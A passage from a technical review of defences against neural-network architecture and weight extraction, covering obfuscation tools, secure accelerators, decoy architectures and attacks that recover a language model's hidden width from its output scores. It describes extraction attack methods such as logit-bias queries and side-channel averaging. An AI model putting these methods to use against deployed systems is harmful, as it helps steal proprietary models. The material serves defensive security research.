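According to Ahmadi and colleagues, a model can learn NeurObfuscator's changes because they follow a pattern. The researchers therefore propose ReDLock, which chooses changes at random. Branching, deepening and skipping each have an independent 50% chance of being applied to each layer, so on average one layer in eight stays the same and one in eight gets all three. ReDLock makes 20 versions of the network this way, attacks each with the sequence model and keeps the one with the highest LER.

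Translation helped much less against ReDLock. The average LER fell from 0.74 to 0.60 on random networks and from 0.74 to 0.64 on the standard ones.

ReDLock doubles the running time because it ignores speed when it chooses changes. The increase is about what one would expect from the slowdowns that Li and colleagues measured for single convolutions. If each of the three changes is applied to half the layers and slows them by the middle of its measured range, the total running time rises by almost exactly 100 percent.

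ReDLock randomises where the changes go, but each type of change still looks the same. For example, a split convolution appears as two or more equal parts and a step that joins them. An attacker might therefore do better with rules for spotting individual changes, or with a larger translation model. Ahmadi and colleagues tried only one model.

Security engineers usually assume that an attacker knows everything about a defence except its secret key, which is called Kerckhoffs's principle. *ML-Assisted Power Side-Channel Attacks on ML Accelerators in Shared FPGAs* (2026) applies this principle to a defence that alters power traces by a fixed, public rule. When the attackers retrained their classifiers on altered traces, one classifier's accuracy rose from 45.5 to 56.5 percent. The paper concludes that such a defence is only obfuscation, and suggests using a new secret pattern for every run.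 ReDLock, by contrast, makes its choices once, so the finished program behaves the same way on every run.

### Why the reported slowdowns differ

Ahmadi and colleagues found that NeurObfuscator increased running time by 37 percent on average, far more than the 2 percent in the tool's own paper. It also protected the networks less well. The two tests differed in several ways:

| | Li and colleagues | Ahmadi and colleagues |
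|---|---|---|
| Networks | ResNet-18 | VGG-11, VGG-13, ResNet-20, ResNet-32 |
| Pictures | Large | Small |
| Graphics processor | RTX 3090 | RTX 2080 Ti |
| Latency budget | 2% | Not given |
| Extra running time | 2% | 37% |
| LER before translation | 2.44 | 0.64 |

Ahmadi and colleagues may have set a larger latency budget. Small input images could also explain part of the difference, as in the DynaMO tests, because added operators increase latency proportionally more when layers run quickly. But a larger budget should have raised the LER, so it can't explain the weaker protection. A developer would have to measure latency and LER on their own network and processor.

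### What the stolen architecture was worth

Ahmadi and colleagues also tested whether the recovered architecture helps an attacker fool the target, a VGG-11 network. They trained substitute models on the target's answers, used them to make adversarial images, and counted how often the target gave a wrong answer.

| Network used to make the pictures | Success rate |
|---|---|
| The target itself | 98% |
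| Public ResNet-34 | 88% |
| Architecture recovered from NeurObfuscator's disguise | 75% |
| Public Inception-V3 | 48% |
| Architecture recovered from ReDLock's disguise | 40% |
| Public GoogLeNet | 14% |
| Disguised architecture, either tool | 0.3% |

The rise from 0.3 to 75 percent is weaker evidence than it seems that the architecture is worth stealing, because a public ResNet-34 did better and an attacker can download it without recording any traces. GoogLeNet did badly, so the choice of public network matters, but an attacker who can query the target could try several and keep the best.

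The 0.3 percent is also a poor baseline because the substitute with NeurObfuscator's disguised architecture never learned the task in these tests. It stayed close to guessing, so its failure is weak evidence of what a working substitute would achieve. The paper also describes an attack that combines each substitute with the same three public networks. If the 0.3 percent comes from that combination, it is hard to see how adding one bad network could ruin pictures that ResNet-34 alone makes so well. The 75 percent may be a best case too, because the paper also gives an average of 51.7 percent.

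DeepSniffer found a larger benefit from stealing the architecture, with the recovered designs clearly beating other networks of the same family. Its test counted an attack as successful only if the target gave one particular wrong answer, whereas Ahmadi and colleagues counted any wrong answer. Knowing the architecture probably matters more for the harder goal of forcing a particular answer.

Hiding a network's layers therefore seems to do little to stop people from fooling it, at least when they can use a public network in its place. Secrecy is more useful when the design itself is new, for example one that runs faster than any published design. Neither experiment tests this, since VGG-11 and ResNet18 are both public and a competitor has no need to steal them.

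### Oblivious memory and its cost

NeurObfuscator and ReDLock change what a network does, but an attacker can still watch it run. Hardware defences try to make what the attacker sees useless. According to *Efficient Scheduling Exploration for Secure DNN Accelerators* (2026), current designs encrypt a network's data and check it for tampering, but leave memory addresses visible to attacks such as DeepSniffer.

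Oblivious memory hides which addresses a program accesses. *TENNOR* (2026) calls a computation oblivious if its pattern of memory accesses depends only on public information. By this definition, most image networks already hide the user's picture, since they read the same addresses whatever the picture shows. But the network's architecture determines those addresses, so the access pattern can still reveal the architecture.

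The general method for hiding which data a program accesses is oblivious RAM (ORAM), which makes extra reads and writes and keeps moving the data. One common version, Path ORAM, arranges memory as a tree and assigns each block of data to a random path from the root to a leaf. To read a block, the processor fetches everything on its path, assigns the block to a new random path and writes the old path back. An observer sees random paths and can't tell whether two accesses were for the same block.

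This protection is mathematically proven but slow. According to *Palermo* (2024), hiding one access in a 16-gigabyte memory takes an average of 576 accesses with Path ORAM and 470 with Ring ORAM, a later version. The tenfold slowdown that Ahmadi and colleagues cite is much smaller, probably because ordinary programs get much of their data from the cache. Neural networks move a lot of data, and an early version of the DeepSniffer paper, *Neural Network Model Extraction Attacks in Edge Devices by Hearing Architectural Hints* (2019), judged ORAM impractical for graphics processors.

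With ORAM, an observer can still count the accesses. Step 4 of the small network reads about twice as many numbers as step 3, and ORAM wouldn't hide that difference. To hide it, the developer would have to add dummy accesses or slow the faster layers down.

### DNNCloak hides four clues

Che and Wang (2022) argue in *DNNCloak* that attackers use only a few features of the memory traffic, so a chip needs to hide only those. Their design is for accelerators, which are chips built to run neural networks. These chips keep weights and layer outputs in external memory.

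| What the attacker sees | What it reveals | How DNNCloak hides it |
|---|---|---|
| Reads of data that the chip has just written | Where one layer ends and the next begins | Splits convolutions into parts that appear to depend on each other |
| Amount of data moved | Layer dimensions | Keeps a random share of each output on the chip |
| Rate of accesses, about 95 per millisecond for convolutions and 32 for pooling | Layer type | Adds dummy accesses to pooling layers |
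| Addresses of the filters | Where a new layer begins | Scrambles addresses with a secret key |

Suppose DNNCloak splits step 3 of the small network in two. The second part reads the first part's output without needing it, so the two parts look to an observer like separate layers, one feeding the other.

An earlier attack could narrow an unprotected AlexNet down to 24 possible structures. Che and Wang count 1.28 × 10¹³ possibilities if DNNCloak splits each layer into 32 parts on average. That figure assumes the attacker can't tell false boundaries from real ones.

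DNNCloak also shuffles the weights inside each filter and encrypts only the record of their order, which is about 10 percent of the data. The nine weights in a 3 × 3 filter have 9! = 362,880 possible orders, so the right one is harder to guess than Che and Wang report. They give the chance as 1/*m*! for an *m* × *m* filter, which would be one in six for a 3 × 3 filter. In their test, an attacker with a tenth of the training pictures gained no more from the shuffled weights than from fully encrypted ones. However, the weight values stay readable, and they did not test an attacker who uses those values to work out the order.

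In simulations of four networks, memory access took 0.86 times as long with DNNCloak as with no protection, and 1.59 times as long with full encryption. DNNCloak was faster than no protection because it also prunes the network, setting the smallest 40 percent of the weights to zero and not storing them. A developer could prune an unprotected network too, so the figure without pruning, 1.26, is a fairer measure of the slowdown. Because of the pruning, DNNCloak does not strictly preserve the network's function, although accuracy fell by less than 0.1 percent in the network tested.

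### How NeuroPlug resists averaging

Shrivastava and Sarangi report breaking DNNCloak, NeurObfuscator and four other defences. Their attacker averages many runs to cancel random noise, and a dishonest employee may reveal any constant built into the chip. The attacker also rules out layer sizes that would be unusual in published networks. The attacks needed at most 60,000 runs, which the researchers estimate would take 8 to 10 hours on a real chip.

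To find DNNCloak's false dependencies, the attacker looks for data that the chip reads and writes back unchanged. This works only if the encryption always turns the same value into the same bytes. Che and Wang describe encryption that uses fresh random-looking bytes for every write. It would hide whether a value had changed if the chip applied it to layer outputs as well as weights.

Averaging over many runs is a more general problem. Under most defences, the attacker sees *Y* = *X* + *N*, where *X* is the true amount of memory traffic and *N* is added noise. Step 3 of the small network writes 32,768 bytes. If the noise averages 2,000 bytes, the attacker sees an average of 34,768 and subtracts 2,000 to recover the true figure. Using a new random pattern for each run doesn't prevent this, because the average noise stays the same.

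NeuroPlug, the researchers' own design, compresses the data first, so the attacker sees

*Y* = *CX* + *N*

where *C* is the compressed size as a fraction of the original. If *C* is 0.5, the average traffic in the example is 18,384 bytes. Subtracting the noise leaves 16,384, but the true size could be 16,384 bytes without compression, 32,768 at half size or 65,536 at a quarter. *C* depends on the data and the network, so the chip's designers don't know it and can't leak it. An attacker who chooses the input might estimate *C* for the first few layers, so NeuroPlug mixes random data into them. The settings for the noise are part of the encrypted model, and the developer can change them.

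The chip divides each layer's data into tiles and arranges them along a space-filling curve, a single line that passes through the whole three-dimensional array. It compresses neighbouring tiles and packs them into bins of 60 kilobytes, leaving some space empty at random. Every bin takes the same time to process, so an observer sees equal blocks of data moving at equal intervals, with no obvious boundary between layers.

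Shrivastava and Sarangi estimate that an attacker would have to search about 10⁷⁰ combinations of layer sizes for VGG16, compared with 10²⁶ if NeuroPlug only added noise. For ResNet18, they estimate 10¹⁹⁶. These estimates depend on what the attacker knows about typical compression, and they apply only if the attacker needs an exact match. DeepSniffer's substitutes were useful even with the wrong dimensions, so an attacker might settle for a much looser match.

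A more direct test measured the correlation between memory traffic and the layer property the attacker wanted to recover. The correlation was 0.96 with NeurObfuscator, 0.92 with DNNCloak and 0.24 with NeuroPlug, close to the 0.21 for random data. NeuroPlug was also the closest to random data overall on other measures, though it still leaked more than random data on some of them.

In simulations, NeuroPlug ran about 15 percent faster than DNNCloak, because compression saves more traffic than the noise adds. Its main drawback is that it needs extra circuits on the chip, which take up 1.58 square millimetres, compared with 5.5 for the accelerator they would protect, and use 130 milliwatts. A developer can't add them to phones already on sale. An observer can still see that a network has shortcuts, but can't easily tell where they start.

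NeuroPlug's threat model leaves out power and electromagnetic attacks. *Securing Deep Learning Hardware* (Mohammadi, Hashemi and Mohammadi, 2026), a survey, lists several defences against them, all of which reduce speed, use more power or take up more chip area. Masking mixes the weights with random numbers during the calculation, and balanced logic makes every operation switch the same number of bits. Both hide the values a chip is processing, but they would probably do less to hide the architecture, because a large layer would still take longer than a small one. Metal shielding blocks electromagnetic emissions, but it does not help if the attacker can open the device.

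### Protecting language models without hiding the layers

Some recent work on language models no longer tries to keep the architecture secret. In *CloakLM*, Jain, Go and Mahajan (2026) assume that the attacker already knows the architecture, and try to protect the weights of models that run on rented servers. They also assume that the attacker can copy a graphics processor's memory or record the data sent to it, but does not control the software that runs the model.

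Such an attacker can normally reassemble the model because its weights sit in long, continuous stretches of memory. CloakLM loads the layers in random order and scatters the weights across memory in 2-megabyte pages. The software keeps a map of where the weights are, so the model runs normally. CloakLM also fills the idle capacity of the connection to the processor with meaningless traffic, which slows copying.

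Jain and colleagues tested this with an attacker who had one input and its correct output, and who tried different orders of the memory fragments until the model worked. Without CloakLM, the attacker rebuilt 11 gigabytes of a Llama model in about eight hours. With it, the attacker could not rebuild even 64 megabytes, because the 32 pages involved have about 2.6 × 10³⁵ possible orders.

The protection adds little delay. Loading a model takes about 1.1 seconds longer per gigabyte, and scattering the pages takes about 1.5 seconds per processor. The researchers measured no slowdown once the model was running, except when they moved the pages again. The meaningless traffic is less effective, since it only increases the time to copy 48 gigabytes from 45 seconds to a little over eight minutes.

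Jain and colleagues say they aim to increase the effort an attack requires, and accept that anyone who can read the map can defeat the defence. An attacker without the map might not need to try every order, because the numbers inside each page are unencrypted and still in sequence. Statistical similarities between pages could therefore reveal which ones belong to the same layer. The published test did not include this attack.

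## Giving the observer a decoy architecture

Zhou, Ren and Xu objected to NeurObfuscator in 2022 on the grounds that an architecture can look nothing like the original and still be a good design. NeurObfuscator searches for the largest difference between the real architecture and the one an attacker recovers, but a competitor who copies a decoy mainly cares how accurate it becomes after training. In one example, the real network classified 77.2 percent of CIFAR-10 images correctly, while a decoy chosen for its difference reached 93.02 percent after training. The example is extreme because the real network was weak, but it suggests that a high LER is a poor guide to how much a copier loses.

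### Searching for a decoy that trains badly

The researchers' own tool, ObfuNAS, searches for decoys that are hard to train. They assume the attacker recovers the decoy's layers and connections perfectly, but not its weights, and can train a network as well as the owner can. The owner runs the decoy with weights chosen to reproduce the original network's outputs, but the attacker has to train it from scratch and will probably arrive at different weights.

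ObfuNAS uses seven function-preserving changes. Three enlarge the network with wider layers, extra layers or larger filters, as NeurObfuscator does. The other four change operators or connections:

- replacing average pooling with a convolution (for 3 × 3 pooling, nine weights of 1/9 give the same average)
- replacing a shortcut with a convolution that copies its input
- adding a false shortcut, whose values the program multiplies by 0
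- adding a false branch, whose operator has only zero weights

A false shortcut can make training harder by tying weights together. Suppose two parallel layers multiply the same input *x* by *w*₁ and *w*₂, and the network adds the results:

*y* = *w*₁*x* + *w*₂*x*

Changing *w*₁ has the same effect on *y* whatever *w*₂ is. Now suppose a shortcut also sends the first layer's output into the second layer:

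*y* = *w*₁*x* + *w*₂(*w*₁*x* + *x*)

The effect of changing *w*₁ now depends on *w*₂, so training has to adjust the two together. The owner avoids this by multiplying the shortcut's values by 0, which restores the first equation.

ObfuNAS treats the choice of changes as a search problem. Among all the decoys *A* that the changes can produce, it looks for

*A*\* = argmax *L*(*w*_A), subject to FLOPs(*A*) < *β*

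Here *L*(*w*_A) is the decoy's error on test pictures after training, FLOPs(*A*) is the number of arithmetic operations it needs, and *β* is the developer's limit. An evolutionary search, similar to NeurObfuscator's genetic algorithm, keeps the decoys with the lowest accuracy. In principle the developer would have to train every candidate to measure its accuracy, which would take a lot of computation.

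### What the copier loses

The researchers avoided that work by using collections of networks whose accuracy is already known or easy to estimate. NAS-Bench-101 lists CIFAR-10 results for 423,624 small networks, all trained the same way, three times each, according to *Neural Predictor for Neural Architecture Search* (2019). NAS-Bench-301 covers about 10¹⁸ networks and uses a trained model to predict their accuracy. From each collection, the researchers chose networks that were among the most accurate for the computation they need.

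| Network | Original accuracy | Decoy accuracy | Points lost | Extra computation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NAS-Bench-101, no. 1 | 84.61% | 82.65% | 1.96 | None |
| NAS-Bench-101, no. 2 | 89.63% | 87.02% | 2.61 | 14% |
| NAS-Bench-101, no. 3 | 93.67% | 92.94% | 0.73 | None |
| NAS-Bench-301, no. 1 | 92.86% | 91.74% | 1.12 | 50% |
| NAS-Bench-301, no. 2 | 93.81% | 92.46% | 1.35 | 47% |
| NAS-Bench-301, no. 3 | 94.46% | 93.14% | 1.32 | 31% |
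| NAS-Bench-301, no. 4 | 94.69% | 93.68% | 1.01 | 20% |

The best result is a loss of 2.6 points for 14% more computation. The two decoys listed as needing no extra computation use only false shortcuts. They would still slow the program slightly in practice, because it has to multiply the shortcut's values by zero and add them.

NeurObfuscator's changes made the first two NAS-Bench-101 networks 2.5 and 2.1 points more accurate after training. This comparison is unfavorable to NeurObfuscator because the researchers set no limit on computation, and those two decoys needed more than four times as much as the originals. A developer who allowed only 2 percent more latency would get much smaller decoys.

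ObfuNAS had almost no effect on the accuracy of eight larger networks from AlphaNet, a family designed for the ImageNet picture collection. The biggest loss was 0.37 points, and three decoys were slightly more accurate than the originals, although all eight needed 12 to 39 percent more computation. Only the changes that enlarge a network were possible on these networks. Zhou, Ren and Xu suggest that AlphaNet's residual connections make larger networks easy to train. Enlarging was also the weakest kind of change on NAS-Bench-301, where it lowered the copier's accuracy by at most 0.05 points when used alone.

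The researchers argue that even one point matters in the search for better architectures, so these losses make copying pointless. That may be true for a competitor who wants the most efficient design, since the decoy is less accurate and often slower. But they tested only a copier who trains the decoy unchanged. A competitor could notice that the copy performs worse than the product, then remove suspicious shortcuts one at a time, retraining after each. The repeated part of a NAS-Bench-101 network has at most nine connections, so this would not take many attempts.

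A later tool, *Phantom* (Bai, Chowdhuryy and colleagues, 2025), applies the same idea to networks that run partly in a TEE and partly on a graphics processor. It uses reinforcement learning to choose small extra layers that make the network perform worse for an attacker but not for an authorised user.

### The decoy that would not train

Ahmadi and colleagues saw a much larger loss of accuracy in their NeuroUnlock experiments. They trained NeurObfuscator's decoy of VGG-11 for 30 epochs (passes through the training images), and its accuracy stayed near 10 percent, compared with about 70 percent for the original.

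The results may differ from the benchmark results because the networks differ. VGG-11 is a plain chain of layers, and inserting more layers tends to make it harder to train. Many benchmark networks have shortcuts that help with this, and every decoy in NAS-Bench-101 has to stay within the benchmark's size limit.

The training method is another possible cause. Ahmadi and colleagues used the same settings for every architecture, and even the original did poorly with them. By contrast, the networks in NAS-Bench-101 trained for up to 108 epochs, according to *Omnipresent Yet Overlooked* (2025), a paper that uses the benchmark. ReDLock's decoy of VGG-11, made with the same kinds of change, learned the task, but more slowly than the original. So the changes don't always prevent training, and a competitor whose network was stuck at 10 percent would probably try other settings before giving up.

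Someone who copies a network by training on its answers may do nearly as well with a decoy architecture as with the true one. In *Attackers Can Do Better*, Oliynyk, Mayer and Rauber (2025) trained substitutes for three CIFAR-10 classifiers. With 1,000 answers from a ResNet-34, a smaller ResNet-18 gave the same answer as the target on 82.5 percent of test pictures, while a substitute with the target's own architecture did so on only 78.7 percent. With 45,000 answers, the two substitutes were almost equal. They conclude that a copier should choose an architecture to suit the data, not to match the target. Both substitutes were pretrained on ImageNet, which probably made the choice of architecture matter less. The targets were also ordinary public designs, so the result may not hold for a new design that is unusually efficient.

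### Hiding pieces of a graph among decoys

An owner sometimes has to give the architecture to another company on purpose. Firms that make networks run faster may keep their compilers secret, so the customer sends them a computational graph instead of installing their software. Gao, Haghifam and colleagues (2024), in *PROTEUS*, present a way to have the graph optimised without revealing it. Their tool, Proteus, works in four steps:

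1. It splits the graph into *n* pieces. It picks a connection at random, merges the two operators it joins, and repeats this until *n* groups remain. After many attempts, it keeps the split with the most even sizes.
2. It generates *k* decoys for each piece. A neural network proposes graphs, and Proteus selects ones similar to the true piece in size and number of connections. A solver then fills in operators that fit together, and Proteus keeps the most realistic combinations.
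3. The outside company optimises all *n*(*k* + 1) pieces.
4. The owner picks out the *n* true pieces and reconnects them.

Splitting the graph is possible because most optimisations involve only neighbouring operators. The cuts do prevent some optimisations. In the small network, for example, a compiler can merge the convolution in step 4 with the addition in step 5 only if they are in the same piece. With pieces of 8 to 16 operators, networks optimised by ONNX Runtime ran 8 percent slower on average, and at most 12 percent slower, than when the whole graph was optimised at once. With another compiler, Hidet, the average slowdown was 2 percent.

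Proteus also preserves a compiler's mistakes. ONNX Runtime's optimisations more than doubled the running time of an unusual network from a research benchmark, and applying them to the separate pieces slowed the network by almost exactly the same amount.

### How hard it is to find the true pieces

To recover the graph, an attacker has to choose one of *k* + 1 candidates for each piece. The choices multiply, so the number of possible graphs is

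(*k* + 1) × (*k* + 1) × … × (*k* + 1) = (*k* + 1)ⁿ

With 11 pieces and 20 decoys for each, the attacker faces 21¹¹, or about 3.5 × 10¹⁴, possibilities. If the owner had sent the whole graph with 20 whole decoys, there would have been only 21. The compiler does about 21 times its normal work in both cases, so splitting the graph makes the attacker's task far harder while adding little work for the compiler. According to the appendix to *PROTEUS*, Hidet normally took 6 seconds per network on average and 22 at most. With 50 decoys per piece, it would take about 5 minutes on average and 18 at most. This increase is acceptable for an automatic compiler, but not for engineers who optimise each piece by hand.

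The formula assumes that the attacker can't tell true pieces from decoys. Gao and colleagues tested this with a classifier trained on pieces and decoys of other networks. They gave the attacker the best possible threshold, which discards as many decoys as it can without losing a true piece. If the classifier recognises a share *s* of the decoys, the number of graphs left is

[1 + (1 − *s*)*k*]ⁿ

| Network | Pieces | Decoys recognised | Possible graphs before | Possible graphs after |
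|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet | 10 | 45% | 1.7 × 10¹³ | 6.1 × 10¹⁰ |
| GoogLeNet | 11 | 35% | 3.5 × 10¹⁴ | 4.3 × 10¹² |
| Inception | 19 | 23% | 1.3 × 10²⁵ | 1.2 × 10²³ |
| BERT | 16 | 91% | 1.4 × 10²¹ | 1.4 × 10⁷ |
| XLM | 25 | 91% | 1.1 × 10³³ | 3.0 × 10¹¹ |

The quality of the decoys matters a great deal. With random operators in the decoy graphs, the classifier narrowed ResNet and XLM to a single possible graph each. Proteus's own decoys did much better, though they protected the image networks more than the language models BERT and XLM. For BERT, an average of fewer than two decoys per piece remained after the classifier ruled out the rest. Thirteen machine-learning researchers also had trouble telling ten true pieces from ten decoys, and were right only 52 percent of the time.

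A better attack could probably reduce these numbers further. The classifier evaluated each piece separately, but true pieces also have to fit together, with the output of one matching the input of the next. A computer could quickly check BERT's 14 million remaining combinations for such matches. An attacker also may not need the whole graph, though Gao and colleagues count the defence as broken only if the attacker finds every piece. If the valuable part is one new block of layers, it could sit in a single piece, hidden among only 20 decoys.

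### A different model on every device

Most apps put the same network on every phone. An attacker can take the model from one phone, use its gradients to make adversarial images, and fool the copies on all the other phones. To prevent this, *Model Exposure on One Device Endangers Others* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) proposes VeilNN, which gives each device its own version of the network.

VeilNN can split a layer in two, merge two unrelated layers, or insert a pair of layers whose outputs add up to their input. For example, one layer might multiply the input by 0.3 and the other by 0.7. VeilNN also adds groups of channels whose effects cancel out in the next layer. Two added channels might both have the value 4, and the next layer would multiply one by 0.5 and the other by −0.5.

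These changes alone would not stop the attack, because every device would still compute the same function and adversarial pictures would work on all of them. Zhang and colleagues make this criticism of ModelObfuscator. VeilNN therefore changes the function slightly as well. It writes a layer's weights as

*W* = *U*Σ*V*ᵀ

where Σ contains the singular values, which set how strongly the layer responds to different patterns in its input. VeilNN alters these values at random, differently for each device, so an input that fools one version may not fool another.

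The researchers argue that an attack's success on a second device is at most *κ* cos *θ*. Here *κ* depends on the task, and *θ* is the angle between the changes to a picture that best fool each device. They calculate the cosine from the altered singular values, Σ₁ and Σ₂:

cos *θ* = tr(Σ₁Σ₂) / √(tr(Σ₁²) tr(Σ₂²))

where tr means the sum of the diagonal entries. For small changes, this formula promises very little. If no singular value changes by more than 10 percent, cos *θ* cannot fall below about 0.98. The protection measured in the tests presumably comes from larger changes, or from small ones that build up over many layers.

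Zhang and colleagues tested VeilNN with five methods of making adversarial pictures. On average, 49 percent of pictures made on one device failed on the others, ranging from 44 percent for PGD to 58 percent for FGSM. Adversarial training, which teaches a network to resist altered pictures, stopped none of the attacks in this setting. In a test that varied how strongly the attacker altered the pictures, retraining the network for each device stopped 30 to 44 percent of attacks, while VeilNN stopped 35 to 57 percent.

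The effect on accuracy is less clear. The researchers report an average loss of 3.29 percent at their recommended strengths of 0.4 to 0.6. They also say the loss stays below 2.5 percent at strengths under 0.6, which is hard to reconcile with that average, and elsewhere they put the limit at 5 percent. A developer should probably expect to lose at least 3 percent.

VeilNN also depends on keeping the original network secret. At a strength of 0.6, an attacker with one device's model fooled other devices 46 percent of the time, while an attacker with the original network succeeded 80 percent. Zhang and colleagues warn that someone who collects models from several devices could reconstruct the original statistically. They designed the architecture changes to prevent this, since weights are harder to compare when the layers differ. Their main results do not include a success rate for such an attack.

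### Three different goals

The three tools aim to deceive different observers, so their results are not directly comparable.

| | ObfuNAS | Proteus | VeilNN |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the observer sees | One complete decoy, without its weights | Every true piece, mixed with decoys | One device's complete model, with its weights |
| What counts as success | The copy is less accurate after training | The observer can't pick out all the true pieces | Attacks made on one device fail on others |
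| Who pays | The developer, for the search; users, in extra computation | The optimiser, in extra work; users, in some lost speed | The developer, for a separate model per device; users, in lost accuracy |

A method that meets one of these goals does not necessarily meet the others. A competitor who takes a VeilNN model from a phone gets a working network that is only a few points less accurate than the original. ObfuNAS can make a copied design less useful, but if every phone has the same decoy and an attacker can read its weights, adversarial images made on one phone will fool the rest. Proteus protects the graph only while another company is optimising it. Once the owner puts the finished network in an app, anyone who can read the app's model can recover the architecture without sorting through decoys.

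## What outputs and weights reveal when the structure is hidden

Function-preserving changes can't hide anything that a network's outputs reveal. A language model's outputs can reveal its width, an important part of its design.

### How scores reveal a language model's width

A language model picks its next token (a word or part of a word) by giving every token in its vocabulary a score. The last layer calculates these scores from a list of *d* numbers called the hidden state, and *d* is the model's hidden width. If *h* is the hidden state and *W* holds the last layer's weights, with one row per token, the scores are

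*z* = *Wh*

The vocabulary is usually much larger than the width (one version of LLaMA has 32,000 tokens and a width of 4,096), so the scores can't vary independently. The table shows this for a tiny model with five words and a width of two.

| Word | Weights | Prompt A, *h* = (3, 1) | Prompt B, *h* = (1, 2) | Prompt C, *h* = (2, −1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cat | 1, 0 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| dog | 0, 1 | 1 | 2 | −1 |
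| sat | 1, 1 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| ran | 2, −1 | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| the | 1, 2 | 5 | 5 | 0 |

An attacker who sees only the scores can check that column C equals column A minus column B. The column for any further prompt would also be a combination of A and B, because only two numbers determine each column. The rank of a table is the largest number of columns that can be chosen so that none is a combination of the others. Here it is two, the same as the width. In general the rank can't exceed the width *d*, and it almost always reaches *d* once the attacker has tried enough different prompts.

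Real scores contain rounding errors, so no column is an exact combination of the others. Attackers instead calculate singular values, which measure how much the scores vary in each independent direction, and look for a sudden drop. Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) tried this on six open models in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, and their width estimates were off by at most one for five of them. The exception was GPT-2 Small, which has a width of 768 but uses only 757 dimensions.

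An attacker can recover the last layer's weights *W* from the same scores, but only up to multiplication by an invertible *d* × *d* matrix *G*. For any such *G*, a model with weights *WG* and hidden states *G*⁻¹*h* produces exactly the same scores, so the attacker can't tell which version is the real one.

### The 2024 attacks on commercial models

Commercial services did not return the full list of scores. OpenAI's interface gave the log-probabilities of only the five most likely tokens, but it also let customers add a bias to any token's score, for example to block unwanted words, and attackers could use this to work out the other scores. Suppose an attacker adds 100 to a rare token's score, which pushes it into the top five. If its log-probability is then 97 higher than that of the token that normally comes first, its score without the bias must be 3 lower than that token's. Each query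 could reveal four tokens' scores this way.

With OpenAI's permission, Carlini and colleagues attacked five of its models and recovered the width of each. OpenAI confirmed that all five widths were correct but asked the researchers not to publish two of them.

| Model | Width | Cost of finding the width | Cost of recovering the last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
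| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | Withheld | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | Withheld | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024), in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*, independently found the same weakness. They collected nearly 6,000 sets of outputs from gpt-3.5-turbo and found the drop between 4,600 and 4,650. Because designers usually choose powers of two, they guessed that the true width was 4,096 and that about 500 corrupted outputs had raised the rank. They also guessed that the model used about 7 billion parameters per token, since most known models of that width are about that size. The second guess is much weaker because width alone doesn't determine the number of parameters.

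Carlini and colleagues had warned the affected companies in December 2023. According to their 2024 post about the attack, Google changed its interface after the standard 90 days and OpenAI followed on 3 March 2024. Both limited queries that combined a bias with log-probabilities. The attack became more expensive but remained possible, because an attacker can still raise a token's bias step by step until the model picks that token. Companies such as Anthropic that had never offered the bias were not exposed.

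Access has narrowed since then. In June 2025, *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions* (2025) described OpenAI's interface as offering both logit bias and the top token's log-probability. By October, according to *Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature* (2025), OpenAI was the only major commercial provider that gave log-probabilities, and it did so for only a few models.

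### Estimating the width from one score at a time

An attacker may not need the bias. *Black-Box Inference of LLM Architectural Properties with Restrictive API Access* (Ellis, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents NightVision, an attack for interfaces that return only the log-probability of the token the model picked. It uses prompts made of unusual sequences, such as emoji and Braille, that lead the model to spread probability across many possible next tokens, so repeating each prompt many times produces many different tokens. The attacker keeps the tokens that appeared for all of the retained prompts, which gives a complete table of log-probabilities, and estimates the table's rank.

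In tests on 32 open models, the estimated width was off by 23 percent on average. It was exactly right for four models and within 10 percent for twelve. The attack used up to 20,000 prompts, each repeated as many as a million times, and cost 12 to 190 times as much as the 2024 method. It used a median of about 400 billion tokens per model, which would cost $400,000 at an illustrative price of one dollar per million tokens.

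NightVision also estimates the number of layers from the time the model takes to start answering. For long prompts, this time is roughly

*T* ≈ *βLℓ*²*d* + *α*

where *L* is the number of layers, *ℓ* is the prompt's length, and *α* and *β* are constants that the attacker measures on known models. For models with at least 3 billion parameters, the estimates of depth were off by about 50 percent on average, even when the attacker knew the width. For a model with 32 layers, that could mean an estimate of 16 or 48. A commercial service also runs on hardware and software that the attacker hasn't measured, which would probably make the estimate worse.

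### Defences that change the outputs

The rank is a property of the outputs, so a company that publishes scores has to alter them to hide the width. Carlini and colleagues suggest adding extra columns to *W* and feeding them random numbers. They made GPT-2 Small look 1,024 wide instead of 768 this way. They also suggest splitting the last layer in two with a nonlinear step between the halves. This would raise the rank, but *The Geometry of Last-Layer Model Stealing* (2026) argues that an attacker could still find a narrow layer behind such a step by measuring the curved surface on which the scores lie.

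An attacker can reduce random noise by repeating a prompt and averaging the answers. In tests reported in *Can Watermarking Techniques Help Prevent LLM Model Stealing?* (Boyle, Hajiaghayi and colleagues, 2026), about 40 repetitions were enough to weaken independent noise. The paper's defence calculates the noise from the hidden state and a secret key, so the same prompt always gets the same noise and averaging doesn't remove it. Before adding the noise, the defence passes the scores through a function that preserves their order but changes their spacing, which makes the noise less likely to change the model's top choices.

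This version resisted every attack tested on the language model Mistral-7B. The model's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell from 57.8 to 56.6 percent, but its output probabilities changed far more than they did with simple noise. The defence therefore suits customers who only want the model's text, but those customers don't need the probabilities anyway. For customers who do use the probabilities, removing them altogether might do little more harm.

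Chabanne, Despiegel and Guiga (2020), in *A Protection against the Extraction of Neural Network Models*, also alter the outputs, but to counter attacks that recover the weights of small networks with ReLU activations. Such a network's output is a series of straight segments, with a bend wherever a ReLU switches on or off. For example, 3 × ReLU(*x* − 2) is flat until *x* reaches 2 and then rises with a slope of 3. An attacker who varies *x* can find the bend and read off both numbers. Splitting or reordering the layers doesn't prevent this, because the bends stay in the same places.

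The defence inserts parasitic layers, which are small convolutional networks trained to copy their input with slight errors. Their ReLUs add bends that the original network did not have, so the attacker has more to work out, while the network's predictions stay mostly the same. This is useful for a small network that returns precise numbers, but less so for language models, because these attacks need inputs that can change gradually and language models accept only whole tokens. A competitor who only wants a good imitation can still train one on the outputs, even with their slight errors.

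### When only the weights are secret

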